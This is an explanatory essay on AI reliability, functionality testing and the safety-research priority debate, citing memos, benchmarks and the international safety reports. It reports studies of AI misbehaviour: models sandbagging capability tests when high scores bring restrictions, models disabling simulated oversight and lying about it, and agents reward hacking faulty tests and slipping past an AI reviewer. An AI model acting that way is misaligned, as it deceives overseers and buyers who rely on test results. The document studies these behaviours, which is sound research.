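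In April 2025, White House budget office memorandum M-25-21 required federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. The term covers systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The tests had to reflect the results agencies expected in real use, but an agency's chief AI officer could waive the requirement. The memorandum applied only to federal agencies, so it would not have stopped a state from buying a system like MiDAS.

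For the most capable models, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. As of early November, The Information reported, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were testing for danger, function or both. A model can be dangerous because it works, as when it reliably breaks into computer networks, but passing a test for that danger would not show that it can review benefit claims.

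### Waymo and the cost of waiting

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has unusually good evidence that its product works. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is much more informative than a driving test score because it measures something passengers care about and compares the cars with the realistic alternative. The main weakness is that Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable.

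Waymo could gather this evidence only by putting cars on the road. Serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes an enormous number of miles. Crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven, so even 270 million miles of ordinary driving would involve only about three deaths, too few for a firm comparison.

A system with a good average record can also fail in particular conditions. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, a count of injury crashes would not include them.

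Opponents of proof in advance could reasonably cite Waymo's example. If California had demanded 270 million driverless miles before allowing any, Waymo could never have started, and if its figures are right, more people would have been injured. But the 2022 demand applies to *mass* deployment, which leaves room for trials. A regulator can begin with test tracks and safety drivers, then allow a small fleet, and let it grow as the evidence comes in.

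The wait would often be much shorter. Checking a sample of Michigan's fraud findings would probably have taken weeks, and the state would have lost little except penalties it had no right to collect.

### One model, many uses

A driverless car has one job, but a general-purpose model may summarize a medical record, screen a job applicant and explain a lease. Nobody can test every use of such a model before release. Mukundan and colleagues, of Ashoka University in India, agree that an average benchmark score can't guarantee performance in open-ended use, because nobody knows in advance what users will ask. They propose examining each important claim that an institution bases on a system's output. The institution would have to justify the claim in a document called a Validity Case.

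Mukundan and colleagues' main example is an employer that wants to reject applicants automatically, using a model that predicts who will stay for a year. The model has predicted this well for past employees, and managers take a low score as a sign of poor diligence. Mukundan and colleagues separate the claims that the model can predict retention, that the score measures diligence, and that rejecting people with low scores improves hiring. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the other two. A low score may have causes other than poor diligence, since people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. The employer also has records only for people it hired, so it can't use them to tell how well the model works for the kind of applicants it used to reject.

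More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose a university predicts students' grades from their test scores, and that the quality of their schools also affects both. If the university leaves out school quality, the estimated effect of a test point changes from its true value β₁ to

β₁ + β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

where X₁ is the test score, X₂ is school quality and β₂ is the effect of school quality on grades. If β₁ is 0.5, β₂ is 0.4 and the ratio of covariance to variance is 0.5, the university will estimate 0.7. The extra 0.2 comes from schooling. The prediction may still be useful, but a university that reads the whole 0.7 as academic potential will underrate students from poor schools, however many records it collects.

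A Validity Case would state what the output means, whom it applies to and which assumptions could undermine it. It would also name who must answer challenges and who can suspend the system. An assessor could then approve a limited use, ask for more evidence or require the institution to withdraw a claim. If later evidence contradicted an approved claim, the institution would have to stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions. In the hiring example, the employer would immediately have to stop talking about diligence, and could not reject anyone automatically until it had evidence about real applicants and the policy's effects. Mukundan and colleagues would allow controlled trials to gather this evidence, which partly answers the worry about delay.

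This approach also makes it clearer what to test. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean and others in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Those who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, even though the models did well when tested alone. Some users left out important information, and others did not follow good advice. Newer models may well do better, but a hospital that wants to offer patients a chatbot still needs to test it with patients.

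The proposal is a sensible reply to the objection that a general-purpose model has no single use to test, but nobody has shown that it works in practice. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a completed template "alone provides no assurance". The proposal could also be expensive, because each customer would have to justify its own use of the model, and do so again for each new version, even though the developer can share evidence about the model with all of them.

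Informal use is harder to deal with. The intelligence analyst who asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo was apparently improvising, and nobody writes a Validity Case for an improvised question. The military could forbid analysts to rely on chatbots for unapproved purposes, but it would then need a way to detect violations.

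## Unreliable and powerful models, and what safety research should put first

Raji and colleagues were especially dismissive of the fear that people will lose control of a very intelligent AI system, calling this fear "extremely premature". They argued that anyone who thinks AI is dangerous because it will work too well must first assume that it works at all. They added that worrying about giving a machine the wrong goal assumes the industry can get its systems to carry out any clearly stated goal.

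Raji returned to priorities in a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, *AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future*. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna made a similar case in Scientific American, arguing that the real threat from AI is wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not extinction. Their list includes harms that can occur when a tool fails, such as a wrongful arrest after a false face match, and harms that occur when software does what its users want, such as deepfake pornography. A policymaker could therefore prioritize present harms without making functionality the priority.

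### The international safety reports

The literature on AI safety came to include the other half of the 2022 argument, that products hurt people when they fail, alongside the concern about control. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an evidence survey commissioned by governments at a 2023 summit, reprinted the taxonomy of failures and treated functionality and loss of control as separate risks. One of its examples of a functionality problem was GPT-4, which OpenAI said had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. The model ranked substantially lower against first-time test takers, and some lawyers who relied on it faced severe professional consequences for inaccurate citations.

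The 2024 survey found broad agreement that the AI systems of the time posed no significant risk of loss of control because they weren't capable enough. That supports Raji and her co-authors' view of the systems they knew. But experts disagreed about future systems, and controlling those might require fundamental technical progress. If such progress takes many years, people have to start working on it while the systems are still weak, so concern about a distant danger isn't necessarily premature.

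The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted modest growth in capabilities relevant to loss of control. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still treated malfunctioning products and loss of control separately, but used the term "reliability" instead of functionality. They found that even leading AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, were unreliable enough to pose risks and limit their use in many settings. Developers could reduce failure rates, but no method could ensure the reliability that critical fields require.

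Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. By that definition MiDAS might count as reliable, since one of its vendors said it worked as the state intended. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the previous year's report, argues more generally that reliability is related to safety but not the same thing.

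The 2026 edition also reports findings that make it harder to prove functionality before release. Models now regularly detect when they are being tested. In some experiments, they scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A test before release is useful only if the system behaves in much the same way afterward, and developers can no longer assume that it will.

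### Measuring reliability

An agent's average score is a poor guide to whether it will succeed tomorrow at something it did today. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. The team works at Princeton and includes Narayanan, the critic of AI "snake oil". They released the study in February 2026 and later extended it to 15 models from 24 months of releases:

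- **OpenAI:** GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (in two settings) and GPT-5.5
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made some tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

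Twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness to such changes, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its success) and safety (how often and how badly the agent breaks rules). The overall score leaves out safety because averaging it in would hide rare disasters.

The metric for outcome consistency shows what accuracy misses. Let p be the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the task's score:

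1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is the average of this score over all tasks. An agent that always passes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two scores 1. Another agent that passes each task 80% of the time scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Both are 80% accurate, but the first agent's owner can learn which two tasks to give to a person, while the second agent might fail any task.

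An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1 for outcome consistency. If it starts to solve a task on half its attempts, its score on that task falls to 0. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, close to the 0.83 of the agent with the best overall reliability. Part of the reason consistency has improved slowly may therefore be that models have begun to solve tasks they used to fail every time.

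Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success and broke fewer rules. Most models handled tool failures well, but many remained sensitive to the wording of requests.

Whether the gains are "small" depends partly on the scale. Overall reliability on the tracker ranges from 0.69 for the worst agent to 0.87 for the best, so the best agent's shortfall from a perfect score is less than half the worst agent's. The GAIA result is stronger evidence that the gains are small, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors on that benchmark but no more reliable.

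### Newer models

One objection is that models will become reliable once they are capable enough. Rabanser and colleagues reply that reliability is guaranteed only at perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Later tests on newer models give the objection some support.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and passed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. That is a large drop, but the model was still very dependable on almost half the tasks. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have passed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but passed only 17.6% of the tasks every time.

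*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long chains of requests to other software, found leading models even more consistent. Their success rates fell by 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when all five attempts had to succeed, while the rate for the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini fell by 26.3 points. The Princeton team had found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so the relationship between size and consistency seems to depend on the tasks.

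Other tests are less encouraging. On *OpenGameEval* (2026), which covers programming in a game engine, the success rate was about 31 points lower when success meant passing all five attempts rather than at least one. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) added hazards to tasks that agents could otherwise do. Scores for the five best models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, mostly because the models now failed some tasks on every attempt. Repeating the original tasks many times would not have revealed this weakness.

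Which model is better may also depend on how someone plans to use it. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five attempts at 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. A programmer who can check several attempts might prefer Opus 5.5, while a company that will act on a single attempt might prefer Astra.

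### Whether the worry is still premature

The conditional in the 2022 argument holds, since a system that does nothing well cannot be dangerous because it works too well. But the failures of narrow products never showed that later systems would be weak. For example, the mistakes of MiDAS's hand-programmed rules were no evidence of what language models could do a decade later.

The word "premature" no longer fits what AI systems can do in 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AI agents could also reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

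Experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research reported that new models had abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Such discoveries help people who repair software as well as people who attack it. This ability also matters for control, because a system that can find flaws in software might be able to use them to get around restrictions.

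That does not make loss of control likely. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they saw early signs of the capabilities, but not at the necessary level. The results in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity are mainly evidence about capability. Laboratory experiments provide some evidence about tendencies. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But researchers set up those situations to elicit such behavior, so the experiments do not show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

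A system can also be both unreliable and dangerous. In the business tests by Li and colleagues, the model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89% of tasks, but every time on only 11%. A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs it to succeed every time, whereas an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt to break into a network has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

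Unreliability offers some protection, because failed attacks can alert defenders and a long secret plan requires many steps to go right. But it also causes harm, and in 2026 a chatbot nearly caused some when it misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo.

### When an agent cheats

Raji and her co-authors treated a system's failure to carry out a clearly stated goal as a reason to doubt the worry about control, but many safety researchers see that failure as part of the worry. In reward hacking, for example, a system gets a high score from a test or training signal without doing the intended task. This can be described either as a product that doesn't work or as a system that pursues the wrong goal.

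Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking with programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the only way to pass was a cheat that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions and told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

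The agents had a clear instruction and could write correct code, so incompetence alone doesn't explain the cheating. The cheating also doesn't show that they had a lasting goal of their own. Many cited the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning, as if it gave them permission. They could also find a working method in the record, which may explain why most copied a cheat even when the record labeled it rejected.

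Cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on the next problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. But in a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents cheat at work.

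The experiments nonetheless show a problem with checking functionality before anything else. A buyer who looked only at the test results would have concluded that the cheating agents worked and the honest ones didn't. To assess functionality properly, the buyer would have had to find out whether the agents were doing the task or only passing the test, which is also a central question in research on misaligned AI.

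### Where scarce effort should go

Companies have a reason to make AI reliable, because customers pay for products that work. Raji and colleagues concede this when they call functionality a safety risk "aligned with profit-oriented goals". If companies will fund reliability work anyway, a charity or public institute might do more good by studying problems that bring in little revenue, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. Greater reliability could even make AI more dangerous, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes would also be better at carrying out a harmful plan.

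But the people an unreliable system harms are often not its customers. Michigan bought MiDAS and landlords choose tenant-screening software, but the errors harm claimants and applicants. A company may respond to its customers' complaints and never hear from the other people its system harms. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that many of AI's harms fall on outsiders, that legal liability for these harms remains unclear, and that competition can push companies to release products sooner.

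Companies may also improve some kinds of reliability and neglect others. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately worked on calibration and rule-following, which have clearly improved. Consistency and agents' ability to tell which of their answers are wrong have improved little. Developers may have paid less attention to these problems, or the problems may be harder to solve. Either would be a reason for outside researchers to work on them.

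The argument about who bears the harm applies equally to functionality and control, because most of the harm would also fall on outsiders if a company lost control of a powerful system. The argument favors work on whichever failures the developer and the buyer can ignore. For reliability, that means putting independent tests of systems used on benefit claimants, tenants and suspects ahead of another general effort to make chatbots accurate. Much of this work requires auditors and statisticians who know the agency using the system, so it need not take many people away from research on control. Policymakers' attention is harder to divide, which was part of Raji's complaint.

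The AI companies, government institutes, academics and civil society groups at the Singapore meeting included both kinds of work in their priorities. They called for benchmarks that better reflect reliability in real use, tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI. They also observed that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Making somebody responsible for using those methods may do more to prevent such incidents than further research.

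### Checking the system, the benchmark and the safeguard

Researchers on either side of this debate can apply the 2022 demand to their own work by first checking whether a system does what its developer claims. One test is rarely enough. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 in a later one. It is unclear from the data whether the model behind the service had changed or its behavior varied that much. A hospital or public agency that relies on such a model would need to keep testing it after purchase.

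Benchmarks can also be flawed. The Princeton team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. On GAIA, the team found that agents were looking up the answers online and that a file the agents could access contained the correct answers. It fixed both problems.

The team's own formula for outcome consistency also needed correction. The February version scored a task zero unless all five attempts ended the same way, so an agent that passed four times out of five got 0 instead of 0.36. Outside readers were able to spot the mistake because the team had published the formula.

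Safeguards deserve the same suspicion, since monitors and reviewers are also products that someone claims will work. Vaid tested an AI reviewer that read the agents' code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. It did very well by that measure, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, even though the record nearly always labeled that cheat as rejected.

Warnings from honest agents worked better in some conditions. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record already contained an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Anyone proposing such a safeguard should therefore measure how much cheating remains with it in place, including after it has missed a cheat.
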